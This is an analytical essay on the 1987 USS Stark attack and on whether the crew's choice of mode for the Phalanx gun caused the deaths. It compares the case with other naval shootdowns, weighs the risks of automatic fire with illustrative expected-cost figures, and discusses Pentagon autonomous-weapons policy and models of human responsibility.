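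A fully working Phalanx might have failed too. In the same month as the attack, a frigate of Stark's class had unreliable results in a planned missile-defence exercise near Puerto Rico, against drones imitating Exocets. *Frigate Reportedly Failed Exocet Test*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the ship failed several times to detect the drones and defend itself with complete success. One anonymous source said that the ship's other radars had tracked the drones and only the Phalanx radar had missed them. The Naval Institute essay gives a more favourable account of what was probably the same exercise, reporting that the ship was rated "adequate" but sometimes lost the track.

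Combat experience does not help in estimating how likely the Phalanx was to stop the missiles that hit Stark. According to Naval Gazing, the gun did not shoot down a hostile missile until February 2024, when the destroyer Gravely used a much later version against a cruise missile in the Red Sea.

Even a missile destroyed by the gun can endanger the ship, because the wreckage keeps moving. Naval Gazing reports that the original specification required the gun to stop missiles at least 230 yards away. Wreckage falling from ten feet takes about 0.8 seconds to reach the water, and at 600 miles an hour it travels about 230 yards in that time, ignoring drag. Most of a missile destroyed beyond that distance would therefore have fallen into the sea, but one destroyed closer to the ship could still have thrown burning propellant into it, and propellant did much of the damage to Stark.

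### Brindel's case against the sensors

Brindel argued in his November 1987 letter, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, that the watch's deficiencies were "not primary causes" of the failure and that the ship's radars and electronics were mainly to blame.

The fault in the air-search radar supports Brindel's case only modestly. The radar's automatic tracker was out of order, and he had sent no casualty report about that either, but the operators still found the aircraft at 70 miles and tracked it by hand until the first missile hit.

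The radar did not show the missiles. The Naval Institute essay argues that it should have, but concedes that an Exocet is only 14 inches across. Covacevich Castex considers the failure normal, since an ordinary search radar sometimes detects such a missile, but not often enough to rely on. *The Stark Was the Right Ship for the Job*, a Los Angeles Times opinion piece from May 1987, also described it as unlikely that the radar would have detected the launch. If these last two sources are right, the radar performed roughly as a well-informed captain should have expected.

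Brindel has a better case about the SLQ-32, the receiver that was supposed to identify hostile radars and missiles by their signals. According to *Electronic Warfare* (1993), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the crew said that it detected the aircraft but did not identify the Exocets. Tests in 1976 had found serious flaws, but the Navy put the system into production the next year. It later made more than 4,200 modifications, costing over $300 million, and in 1989 fleet commanders refused further installations until the defects were fixed.

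The receiver's library of signals may have been out of date on 17 May, a problem the Navy admitted to, according to the U.S. Naval Institute essay. Covacevich Castex points out that the manufacturer permanently stored only Soviet threats, so someone had to load the French-made Exocet separately. Brindel insisted that the Exocet was in the library.

The receiver may have failed, or it may have displayed a warning that nobody saw. Its audible alarm was off, and its operator may have looked away from the screen to answer Moncrief while the other operator was outside arming the chaff. The receiver's records burned, so there is no way to tell which happened.

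The receiver gave one useful warning. According to Rogers's report, as described by the Los Angeles Times, it picked up the aircraft's radar locking on to Stark about a minute before the first hit. The first missile was already in flight by then, but there was still time to select automatic mode.

None of these failures would have stopped the Phalanx from searching for targets, because it has its own radar. The other sensors mattered on Stark because the gun was in standby, so the crew had to learn of the danger before they could use it. Brindel's argument therefore helps to explain why his crew were surprised, but it is a poor defence of leaving the gun in standby, because a captain needs the gun's own radar more when his other sensors are unreliable.

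### The other unused defences

A radio warning before the launch might have made the gun unnecessary. The radar operator asked to call the pilot at 2103, about four minutes before the first launch. The Los Angeles Times reported that Iraqi officials told Rogers's team the pilot was experienced, understood English and was monitoring the international channels, but that he claimed not to have heard Stark's calls. If that is true, he might have missed an earlier call too. But Iraq had an interest in saying so, because a pilot who had ignored a warning would be harder to excuse. The operator would also have had time to repeat the message and try other frequencies.

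Locking a fire-control radar on to the aircraft could have alerted the pilot, if his aircraft carried a radar detector, and could also have helped the crew. Covacevich Castex points out that a radar already tracking the aircraft might have shown the missile separating from it, giving the crew the early warning they lacked. According to Rogers, the crew actually locked on about five seconds before the first hit.

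The ship's Standard missiles were for use against the aircraft. The U.S. Naval Institute essay suggests that if the crew had detected the first launch, they might have had time to shoot at the pilot before he turned away. That could not have stopped the first Exocet, and they would have had to hit him within 70 seconds to prevent the second. Shooting him down before he fired would have worked better, but the crew would have had to kill a supposedly friendly pilot based on a judgment about his intentions.

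Chaff was probably the best alternative once the missiles were in the air. An official told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times, that a missile fired from 11 miles left too little time for chaff or jamming to work, but the missiles were fired from twice that distance. Arming the launchers took 45 seconds, and the Naval Institute essay says that a full cloud could have formed within seconds and might have worked even very late. Chaff did not depend on the Phalanx's wiring or its view past the superstructure, but someone had to fire it, and nobody did so even though the launchers were ready seconds before the first hit.

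### How strong the causal claim is

Automatic mode would have given the crew a chance that standby did not, but it is hard to say that automatic mode alone would probably have saved the ship. The gun would have had enough time and ammunition, but it may not have had a clear view of either missile on the course Stark was holding. The bad wire and the sister ship's results also weaken the case.

The claim that automatic fire would have stopped the missiles is considerably stronger if the ship had also turned. The gun would then have had a clear view of two missiles of the kind it was built to stop, arriving one after the other with time between them. It probably would have hit at least one, but stopping both is less certain. If, for illustration, it had a 70 per cent chance of stopping each missile and the two results were independent, it would have stopped at least one 91 per cent of the time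 but both only 49 per cent of the time. In reality, a faulty wire could have stopped the gun from working against both missiles, so total failure was more likely than the 9 per cent this example implies.

Stopping one missile would not have saved everyone. Nobody has established how many men each missile killed, so even a confident estimate of the gun's performance would not show how many lives it would have saved.

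Automatic mode also mattered more on Stark than it would have on a better-run ship, because nobody was at the gun's control panel. In manual mode, an alert operator would have had about nine seconds to order the gun to fire, and the result might have been much the same as in automatic. The deaths are therefore better evidence against leaving the gun in standby and unattended than against preferring manual to automatic.

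Moncrief could say that automatic mode would have made no difference because the ship had not turned, and that turning would not have helped the Phalanx because it was in standby. Each claim might be true by itself, but he was responsible for both omissions, so he cannot use one to excuse the other. The fair comparison is with a watch that had turned the ship and set the Phalanx to automatic. Such a watch would probably have saved lives.

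## How the case compares with wrongful shootdowns

In a wrongful shootdown, an air defence crew or system destroys a civilian or friendly aircraft that it took for a threat. People then answer for using force, whereas Brindel and Moncrief answered for their ship's failure to use it. It is useful to compare these as opposite errors in a single decision, although the comparison fits the Stark case less well than it first seems to. Every captain has some threshold for shooting, and wherever he sets it, he will sometimes shoot or hold fire when he shouldn't. If so, a navy that punishes one error much more harshly will push its captains toward the error it punishes less.

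### Vincennes, Jarrett and Gettysburg

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the climbing Airbus for an F-14 fighter descending toward them. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led, Captain Will Rogers chose to fire and turned the firing key himself. Two Standard missiles hit the airliner eight miles away. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links its radar, computers and weapons, had tracked the plane correctly and showed it climbing the whole time. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on that data alone.

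Vincennes had two Phalanx guns, and neither played any part in the shootdown. One was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, which presumably kept it from shooting until someone released it. So the crew still kept a human check on that gun during a gunfight, a little over a year after the attack on Stark.

In the next case the gun did fire on its own, but it hit a ship rather than an aircraft. On 25 February 1991 the battleship Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions off Kuwait and launched chaff against a suspected missile. The frigate Jarrett, of the same class as Stark, was two or three miles away with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. According to the official account in the Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, the gun "malfunctioned" and fired a quick burst at the chaff. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds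 hit the battleship. All but one bounced off, and the other went through a guest cabin, which may have been empty, and hurt nobody in it.

The official account says the gun fired during a real Silkworm attack. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the firing in a later false alarm, after a British destroyer's crew saw smoke from a burning oil well and warned of a launch. If TWZ is right, there was no missile when the gun fired. TWZ also reports that Missouri's own four guns did not fire during the earlier, real attack, although its crew had switched them from standby to automatic.

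Jarrett's crew were lucky that nobody died. An account quoted on the naval blog Navy Matters (2016) describes a Phalanx on the USS El Paso that shot down a drone, then fired again at the falling wreckage and hit the bridge of the USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer. The blog is a second-hand source, but the episode is a good reason not to treat wrongful Phalanx fire as harmless.

In the third case, early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired two Standard missiles at American F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the jets for Houthi cruise missiles. The two men in the first jet ejected before it was hit, and the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. As on Vincennes, the captain decided to fire, but this time the equipment was partly to blame. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy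 F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had been failing, and that the men on watch did not know it was down.

The Gettysburg case also weakens an argument against Stark's officers, which is that a captain no longer has to guess the pilot's intentions once a missile is on its way. He still has to be right that it is a missile, and Gettysburg's crew were wrong about that twice within about a minute.

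| Ship | Who or what chose to fire | Harm | Standard applied | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | Nobody fired | 37 of its own crew killed | Performance of duty under military law | Reprimands for Brindel and Moncrief, an admonition for Gajan |
| Vincennes, 1988 | The captain | 290 people on an airliner killed | Rules of engagement and negligence | None; a letter of censure withdrawn |
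| Jarrett, 1991 | The Phalanx, in automatic | Slight damage to Missouri | None named in the published accounts | None reported |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The captain | One jet lost; its crew ejected and survived | Whether the decision was reasonable and prudent | Captain replaced; other measures secret |

In two of the three cases, people misread a contact and fired long-range missiles, so those cases are weak evidence about the danger of leaving a Phalanx in automatic. Jarrett's case is direct evidence of that danger, and so is El Paso's if the account is accurate.

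### How far the two errors mirror each other

The watch on Stark never got as far as weighing whether to shoot. Brindel's case would be the opposite of Rogers's only if Brindel had lost part of his crew after studying the contact, deciding that it was an airliner and holding his fire. The Navy blamed Brindel for a ship that was unready to decide and excused Rogers for deciding wrongly, and it was consistent to treat the first fault as worse.

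The shootdowns also involved omissions, and as on Stark, much of the blame falls on people who could have checked something and didn't. On Vincennes, the officer advising Rogers on air defence passed on shouted reports that the plane was descending without checking the console in front of him, which showed it climbing. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that on the night of the Gettysburg incident, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes, which would also fairly describe Gajan waiting by the chart table on Stark.

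The victims differ more clearly, at least between Stark and Vincennes. Brindel's omissions endangered his own crew, who had accepted some risk by joining the navy, while the passengers on Flight 655 had accepted none. Rogers's error would also be graver under the common view that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, but that view is usually about strangers. A captain has a special duty to protect his crew, as a parent has toward a child, so he can't defend himself by saying that he only let them come to harm.

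The law makes the same distinction. The law of war requires an attacker to take feasible steps to check that a target is military, and it protects civilians of any nationality. It barely covers a captain's failure to protect his own sailors, which is a matter for his own navy, so dereliction of duty was the natural charge on Stark. An American court-martial could also have tried Rogers for dereliction if a prosecutor had thought him negligent, but Fogarty found that Rogers had followed the rules of engagement and that nobody in the Navy had been negligent. The United States offered compensation to the victims' families, and Iran took the dispute to the International Court of Justice, where the two governments settled. Outsiders can bring such claims against a state, while the families of Stark's dead depended largely on the Navy to discipline its own personnel.

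The contrast between crew and outsiders does not apply to the other two cases. Jarrett's gun hit an American ship, and Gettysburg's victims were flying from a carrier the cruiser was there to protect.

### Three captains, two standards

Brindel's career ended with a reprimand. Rogers kept command of Vincennes until May 1989. In 1990 he received the Legion of Merit for his service as its captain, with a citation that did not mention the airliner.

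Part of this difference is easy to defend. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the plane and deciding to fire, and he was fighting gunboats throughout, whereas Brindel had known about the Iraqi aircraft for nearly an hour. Vincennes warned the plane repeatedly, and Rogers held fire until it was well inside the 20 miles at which he had first planned to shoot. His ship was also in the highest category of training and readiness. However, an officer had called out that the contact might be a commercial plane, and Rogers had raised his hand to acknowledge this. Journalists later accused him of provoking the fight with the gunboats and chasing them into Iranian waters.

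The treatment of the subordinates is harder to defend. General Crist, who had appointed Sharp to investigate the Stark attack, also appointed Fogarty. Crist gave Rogers's air defence adviser a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to check that his information was accurate. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that the officer had not been culpable and that the publicity had defeated the purpose of a private letter. The Defense Secretary had the letter withdrawn. Gajan had also failed, for about five minutes, to find out what was happening around him, and he lost his post. His failure was arguably no worse than that of the adviser, who repeated a false altitude with the true one in front of him.

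Crowe and the Gettysburg investigators also judged the captains by different standards. Crowe judged Rogers by what Rogers believed, writing that "given what was in his mind at the time", there was no other prudent course. The Gettysburg investigators measured their captain's decision against the "totality of information available" to him, as quoted by TWZ, and concluded that it was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*.

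How a captain is judged depends heavily on the standard used. Rogers looks much worse if his decision is compared with all the information available on his ship, because that included the correct altitude. Gettysburg's captain looks better if he is judged only by what he believed, because he thought cruise missiles were coming. So does Brindel, who believed his ship was at a higher state of alert than it was. A navy can reasonably use either standard, or ask whether a captain's beliefs were careless, but it needs to use the same one whether he used force or withheld it.

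The Navy has not made public how severely it punished Gettysburg's captain. Marine Corps Times reports that he was relieved in January 2025, but The Washington Times (2025) notes that he left after a standard two-year tour and that the censored report does not say whether he was fired for cause. A senior Navy official said there had been measures against "all the operators involved". According to Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, these could range from losing a watch qualification to procedures under the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Other crews can learn little about which conduct the Navy punishes if it keeps the results secret.

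One superior, fleet commander Vice Admiral George Wikoff, publicly accepted blame, writing that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the strike group. In the Stark case, nobody above Brindel made a comparable admission in the published endorsements of Sharp's report.

### Weighing the two errors

Suppose that a captain sees a known attack flight approaching and has to choose a mode for the Phalanx. He can compare the two risks with five quantities:

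- *p* is the chance that this flight attacks his ship.
- *q* is the chance that the gun, left in automatic during the approach, fires at something harmless.
- *A* is the cost of a successful attack.
- *W* is the cost of a wrongful engagement.
- *r* is the share of *A* that automatic mode would be expected to save, compared with the mode he would otherwise use.

Automatic mode is the better choice when *p* × *r* × *A* is greater than *q* × *W*, which means *p* has to be greater than *qW* / (*rA*).

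The numbers below are illustrative, except that *A* is 37, the number of men who died on Stark. A *W* of 5 represents a helicopter crew. The gun cannot reach an airliner at cruising height, so the 290 deaths on Flight 655 would be the wrong figure here, though that kind of figure would suit a decision to fire a Standard missile.

| Assumption | *q* | *W* | *r* | Automatic is better if *p* is above |
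|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alternative is standby | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 in 37,000 |
| A wrongful engagement counts ten times as heavily | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 1 in 3,700 |
| The alternative is manual with an alert operator | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 0.1 | 1 in 740 |
| The gun also makes ten times as many mistakes | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 0.1 | 1 in 74 |

The break-even chance of attack varies by a factor of 500 across the table. Much of that variation comes from assumptions about the gun and about how much worse it is to kill a bystander than to lose a sailor, and reasonable officers could disagree about both. A captain with an alert operator also needs a higher chance of attack to justify automatic mode, because the operator can do most of the same work in manual mode.

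Choosing between standby and manual does not require such an estimate. Manual adds almost nothing to *q*, so it is better than standby at practically any value of *p*, provided someone is at the panel.

### Learning from 330 flights

Brindel's best evidence about *p* was that Iraqi aircraft had flown some 330 anti-ship missions in nine months without attacking an American warship. But that record is still compatible with a fairly high risk.

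If each mission had a 1 in 330 chance of ending in an attack on an American warship, and the missions were independent, 330 missions would still pass without an attack about 37 per cent of the time. At 1 in 110, this would happen about 5 per cent of the time, so by the usual statistical convention the record rules out only risks above roughly 1 in 110. Three of the four break-even points in the table are below that, so a captain could not tell from the record whether the risk was above or below them. To show with the same confidence that the risk was below 1 in 3,700, he would have needed about 11,000 missions without an attack, which would have taken 25 years at the Iraqis' rate of flying.

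Even this overstates how informative the record was. Many of the 330 flights presumably never came near an American ship. If only 33 did, the record rules out only risks above about 9 per cent. American crews had also warned off some of the pilots who did come close. The record also gave cause for concern, because Iraqi aircraft had fired more than 100 Exocets in the Gulf, according to the U.S. Naval Institute essay.

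An aircraft's behaviour also gives a captain evidence about whether it will attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the initial risk is 1 in 330, that every attacker turns toward its target, and that one harmless flight in 50 makes a similar turn. By Bayes's rule, the turn raises the chance of an attack to about 13 per cent, which is above every break-even point in the table. The case for selecting automatic when the aircraft turned toward Stark at 2105 is therefore strong under all these assumptions, but the case for leaving it on all evening depends heavily on which assumptions one accepts.

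The experience of Vincennes's crew could mislead them in the other direction. According to the Department of Defense report on Flight 655, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges from 2 June to 2 July 1988, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A sailor who had listened to them would naturally expect an aircraft that needed challenging to be military. Airliners were common, with at least 1,775 commercial flights passing through one regional control centre in a single week that July, but few appeared in the count because they seldom needed challenging.

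### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats *p* as fixed, but a crew can lower it with a radio warning. A warning can fail, though. Fogarty thought the pilot of Flight 655 was probably too busy after take-off to be listening to the emergency frequency.

Commander Steve Smith, who captained the destroyer Chandler in the Gulf in 1988, said it was difficult to keep a crew at general quarters for more than eight hours because they became exhausted. A tired watch makes more mistakes of both kinds, so a captain who keeps his ship at its highest alert all day may raise *q* and lower his chance of stopping a real attack.

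Hindsight distorts judgments of both errors. After the Exocets hit, it is hard to remember that an attack had been far from certain when Brindel went to his cabin. After Flight 655 was shot down, it was equally hard to imagine how anyone could have seen a fighter. A fair inquiry has to consider what the captain could have known and what he could easily have checked. Brindel still does poorly by that standard, because he could have asked in a few seconds whether someone was at the Phalanx.

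The formula also omits the captain's own career. If his superiors ruin captains who are caught unready but protect those who shoot by mistake, he has a personal reason to set his threshold for firing lower than the lives at stake would justify. Rogers could not have known that he would be exonerated, but he could have known what had happened to Brindel a year earlier. This is an inference about incentives, and a captain in danger may well think more about his crew than about his record.

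### Stark's effect on later crews

Brindel said in the interview collected by Time that Stark "probably contributed" to Rogers's decision. He had an interest in saying so, since it made his own restraint look less foolish, but Fogarty's report also lists the Stark incident among sixteen grounds for the decision to fire, and elsewhere calls the thought of it an important human factor. The evidence from Rogers himself is weaker. The report separately lists sixteen indicators that he recalled using. One is blacked out, and Stark is not among the other fifteen. The Stark attack was probably part of the background that made a threat seem plausible, along with the gunboats, the recent arrival of Iranian F-14s and warnings of an attack over the July holiday.

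If Brindel's story about the near-shootdown of an Iranian 747 is true, the pattern goes back further, and each crew was guarding against the previous crew's mistake. This account may be too neat, because a lesson about airliners hardly explains why Stark was unready.

The crew of the destroyer Chandler drew a better lesson. In February 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Probe Urged in Missile Firing Near U.S. Warship*, an Iraqi bomber flew up behind a tanker convoy that the ship was escorting. Smith, the ship's commander, sent his crew to general quarters and warned the pilot by radio. When that failed, he fired two flares. The bomber veered away and launched two missiles, one of which turned unexpectedly and came within eight miles of the convoy. Smith was about a minute from firing a Standard missile at it, and his Phalanx was set to fire automatically if the missile came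 close.

He never had to shoot. Captain Bill Kelley, the squadron's commodore, was on board and said afterward that firing "would have been correct" but that the two escorts, Chandler and the frigate Reuben James, "were not incorrect" to hold fire. It was easier for Kelley to be generous because nobody had been hurt, but this was a sensible way to judge a close decision, and it made clear that both ships had been ready to make one.

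## Whether commanders have a duty to switch on automatic defences

Commander Smith set Chandler's Phalanx to fire by itself at any missile that came close. The Stark case does not establish that captains in his position have a general duty to do the same, so such a duty needs a separate argument. The Navy punished two of Stark's officers after an attack in which their gun never fired, but their fault was much broader than the gun's mode, and the surviving findings do not specify that they should have chosen automatic mode.

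### The argument and its weak points

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A commander must take the measures needed to protect the unit.
2. Against some attacks, only automatic fire is fast enough.
3. A commander can keep the danger of automatic fire to other people acceptably low.
4. So automatic fire must be on whenever such an attack is reasonably possible.

A commander's duty to protect the crew does not require every measure that would make them safer. Accepting danger is part of a warship's purpose. Stark would have been safest in port, but nobody thinks Brindel should have kept it there. A commander can reasonably accept some risk to the crew for the sake of the mission or to protect the lives of other people nearby.

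The best reply is to weaken the premise, so that a commander must take a protective measure unless there is a good reason not to, such as the mission or other people's safety. The weaker premise still supports the argument, because putting a gun in automatic seldom interferes with a mission. A captain who leaves a defence off therefore needs a reason, and Brindel gave one for manual mode but never for standby.

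The claim about speed is true of some attacks, but the attack on Stark is a poor example. An alert operator in manual mode would have had about nine seconds to order the gun to fire at an Exocet, which is probably long enough. A missile flying at 1,500 miles an hour would cover the same 2,600 yards in about three and a half seconds, and several missiles arriving together would leave little time for each. Manual mode may be little better than standby against attacks like those.

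A defender of the argument can reply that the nine seconds are available only if somebody is watching the panel. People get tired, look away and go to the toilet, as Stark's operator did, whereas a gun in automatic doesn't depend on anyone's attention. This is a good reason to use automatic when a crew can't keep someone at the panel. But Stark's crew could have kept someone there, which would have met most of the need for automatic.

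The danger to other people is the hardest part of the argument to settle. Jarrett's gun fired at chaff and hit a battleship, and the people endangered by such a mistake have no say in the captain's choice. This was still a concern in June 2026, when a U.S. senator asked the Defense Secretary how a planned revision of Pentagon policy would prevent autonomous systems from hitting American service members, according to Senator Gallego's office.

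A captain can reduce this danger by keeping the gun in automatic for only a few minutes, while a suspected attacker approaches and he knows where his own helicopters are. He also needs a working gun and a crew that has practised with it, and Stark was weak on both. Its Phalanx had a bad wire and was overdue for calibration. According to the U.S. Navy's findings, ships in the Gulf had no procedure for requesting aircraft to track or targets to shoot at, because the command had neither to offer. A navy that wants captains to trust automatic fire has to give them the means to test it. Brindel was responsible for the overdue calibration, but he could not have arranged practice targets.

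Even if all three premises are true, "reasonably possible" is too low a threshold. In the Gulf in 1987 an attack was reasonably possible nearly all the time, so the gun would have had to stay in automatic mode even when helicopters were landing. A better conclusion is that a captain must select automatic mode when an attack is likely enough to outweigh the danger to others, and when an operator using manual mode could not defend the ship nearly as well.

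This narrower duty would have applied on Stark by 2105, when the aircraft turned toward the ship, unless someone had taken the operator's seat.

### Three captains

Suppose three captains face the same Iraqi aircraft on the same evening, with the same warnings from their command. The first leaves the Phalanx in standby with nobody at the panel. The second keeps it in manual, with an operator watching and the rest of the crew alert. The third switches it to automatic when the aircraft turns, and the gun shoots down a friendly helicopter.

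Under the Stark findings, the captain was at fault for leaving the gun on standby because he was responsible for protecting his ship, knew that an attack flight was coming, and left out a precaution that would have endangered almost nobody. He would have been at fault even if the pilot had flown past, because dereliction of duty doesn't require harm. But a captain in a quiet ocean, with no attack flight within hundreds of miles, could reasonably leave the gun on standby.

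The captain who chose manual mode is harder to judge if his ship is hit. Suppose that the control panel displays a recommendation to fire, the operator hesitates for a few seconds too long, and 37 sailors die. Under the original argument, the captain is to blame if the attack was too fast for manual mode. The Stark findings do not apply to him, because he took the step that Sharp found nobody on Stark had taken. He should have to explain why he expected manual mode to be fast enough, and against an Exocet he would have a reasonable answer.

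The findings do not cover the captain whose gun hit the helicopter either, since nobody on Stark used automatic mode. Whether he is to blame depends on how he came to use it. If he checked where friendly aircraft were, kept the gun in automatic only while the threat lasted, and had no reason to doubt its radar, he did what the narrower duty required. He was careless with other people's lives if he left it in automatic all day to spare his crew from having to watch.

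| Captain | Stark findings | Narrower duty to automate |
|---|---|---|
| Standby, empty seat | Condemn him | Condemns him |
| Manual, alert crew | Do not reach him | Clears him if manual was fast enough |
| Automatic, hits a friendly helicopter | Do not reach him | Clears him if he took care over when and where |

A navy that adopted the duty would be ordering captains to run a small risk of a wrongful shootdown, so it could not then punish a careful captain when one occurred (the third row of the table). Otherwise every captain would face punishment for leaving the gun off if a missile hit the ship, and for turning it on if it fired at the wrong target. The victims' families would still deserve compensation, but the government could pay it without finding the captain at fault.

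### What present rules cover

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, whose current version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated", can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A Phalanx in automatic mode fits this definition, even though an operator can override it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) compares the directive's operator-supervised category to having a "human on the loop", who watches the machine and can step in.

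The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised systems that defend crewed platforms, including ships, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that the systems target materiel, which includes anti-ship missiles. The exemption gives some support to the claim that the danger of such weapons is acceptable, because the Pentagon thinks ordinary testing and approval are enough for them. But it governs what the armed forces may develop and field, not which mode a captain should select.

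The directive's rule about personal conduct covers "persons who authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" these weapons. They must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. On the natural reading, a captain who leaves his gun in standby does not authorise or direct its use. A lawyer might argue that choosing standby counts as operating the gun, but any duty to protect the ship would still come from the rules of engagement, which bind the captain anyway.

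The policy also aims to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, but it has no matching aim for attacks that a crew fails to engage. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving undefined. A captain could cite that phrase to defend leaving automatic mode off. It would be a weaker defence for leaving the gun on standby, because the gun then can't fire even if he judges that it should.

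Designers must give operators clear feedback on a weapon's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating it, and this requirement might have helped on Stark. If Brindel believed before the attack that the gun was in manual, a clear display on the bridge could have shown him his mistake without obliging anyone to choose automatic.

The directive's current wording may not last. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The 90 days ended in early September, and it is unclear whether a new version has come out. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum also orders faster adoption of AI and reverses several oversight requirements.

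In a letter about the revision, Gallego (2026) asked what would offset the risks if the revision limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment over force. A blanket order to keep automatic defences on would limit that ability, so his concern counts against a rigid duty to automate, but much less against a duty to consider which mode to use and choose one.

The eleven guiding principles that governments endorsed at the UN weapons talks in 2019 are also mainly about use. Under these principles, people must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, and states must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using them. Deciding not to use a weapon is arguably a decision on its use, but the principles do not explicitly cover it. Under another principle, states should consider how the technology could help them comply with international law. That could be a reason to use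 an autonomous weapon where it spares civilians, but it is a weak basis for a duty to protect one's own sailors, a matter the law of war mostly leaves to each navy.

Binding international rules on autonomous weapons could affect whether commanders can have a duty to switch on automatic defences. Negotiators who mainly want to restrict such weapons are unlikely to require commanders to use them. If the rules required a person to approve every shot, they would in effect ban automatic mode, and nobody could blame a captain for leaving it off. A rule requiring supervision and the ability to intervene would allow automatic mode without requiring it.

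None of these texts excuses an officer in Brindel's position. The older duty to protect the ship applies regardless of what they omit, and they were not written to define a captain's duties to his crew.

### Measuring the human share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018), two engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed a way to quantify how much a person contributes to what an automated system does. They separate role responsibility, which is a person's duties, from causal responsibility, which is the person's actual influence on the outcome. They measure causal responsibility with entropy, the uncertainty of an outcome in bits, and mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

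They conclude that a person's causal share is often low even when the person has a major function. In manual mode, an operator with nine seconds to decide and no information except the panel's recommendation will usually follow it. Manual mode may therefore keep less human control over the gun than a captain hopes, which weakens one reason for preferring it. The operator can still usefully hold fire if someone else reports that a helicopter is close by.

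The method works badly when the person leaves the system off. A simple measure of the captain's share is the proportion of the uncertainty about whether the gun fires that remains once one knows whether a missile is coming. Suppose a missile comes on half of all approaches, the captain selects automatic at random on half of all approaches, and the gun fires whenever both happen. The gun then fires on a quarter of approaches, and the uncertainty about its firing is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether a missile is coming leaves 0.5 bits on average, all due to the captain's choice, so his share is 0.5 / 0.81, or about 62 per cent.

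If the captain always selects automatic, his share is zero, because the missile alone determines whether the gun fires. If he always leaves the gun in standby, it never fires, so there is no uncertainty to divide and his share is undefined. An average over many approaches is therefore the wrong tool for judging a captain who sticks to one habit, because it gives him no positive share whether the habit protects his crew or exposes them.

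Douer and Meyer also describe an earlier model, from other researchers, that suits an inquiry better because it assesses a single past event. It gives a person a share of responsibility equal to 1 / (*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for that person's choice to decide the outcome. If Stark's gun had a clear view and would have worked, changing the mode would have been enough by itself, so *N* is 0 and the share is 1. If the missiles came in through the blind arc, the ship would also have had to turn, and the share falls to one half. If the bad wire would have kept the gun from working as well, the share falls to one third.

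By these figures, the causal case against choosing standby weakens as other things go wrong, but the blame should not fall in the same proportion. The model was designed for groups in which different people make different choices, whereas Moncrief could have ordered both the turn and the change of mode. If his orders count as a single choice, *N* goes back to 0 for the blind arc.

Role responsibility is the more important idea for an omission. Douer and Meyer warn that an operator can have a duty without enough authority or control to fulfil it, as would happen if a captain forbade an operator to touch the mode switch. Brindel had enough authority, since he controlled the gun, the watch and the ship's course. His causal share is hard to calculate because the gun was switched off, but that does not reduce his duty.

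### Deciding in advance

The philosophy paper *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) makes a more practical suggestion, that commanders authorise an autonomous system's actions beforehand in a written "advance control directive". It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. One of the paper's examples is a countermeasure that fires at an incoming missile faster than a person can understand what is happening.

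Commanders would prepare by using the system in training, trials and simulations, slowed down where necessary to give them time to think through each decision. They would need to be confident that it could identify legitimate targets, and they would remain accountable for deploying it. After an incident, investigators could compare what happened with what the commander had authorised.

An order of this kind for Stark might have required the crew to put the Phalanx in manual and keep someone at the panel whenever anyone reported an attack flight heading toward the ship. When the aircraft came within 38 nautical miles, an Exocet's nominal range, the crew would have had to select automatic and turn the ship to give the gun a clear view. They would have had to go back to manual when the aircraft left or a friendly helicopter approached.

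The aircraft crossed that line about three minutes before the first launch. The watch missed the aircraft's turn toward the ship but tracked its distance continuously, so they would have been much less likely to miss a trigger based on distance. An alert watch could have followed such a rule without deciding whether the pilot meant harm.

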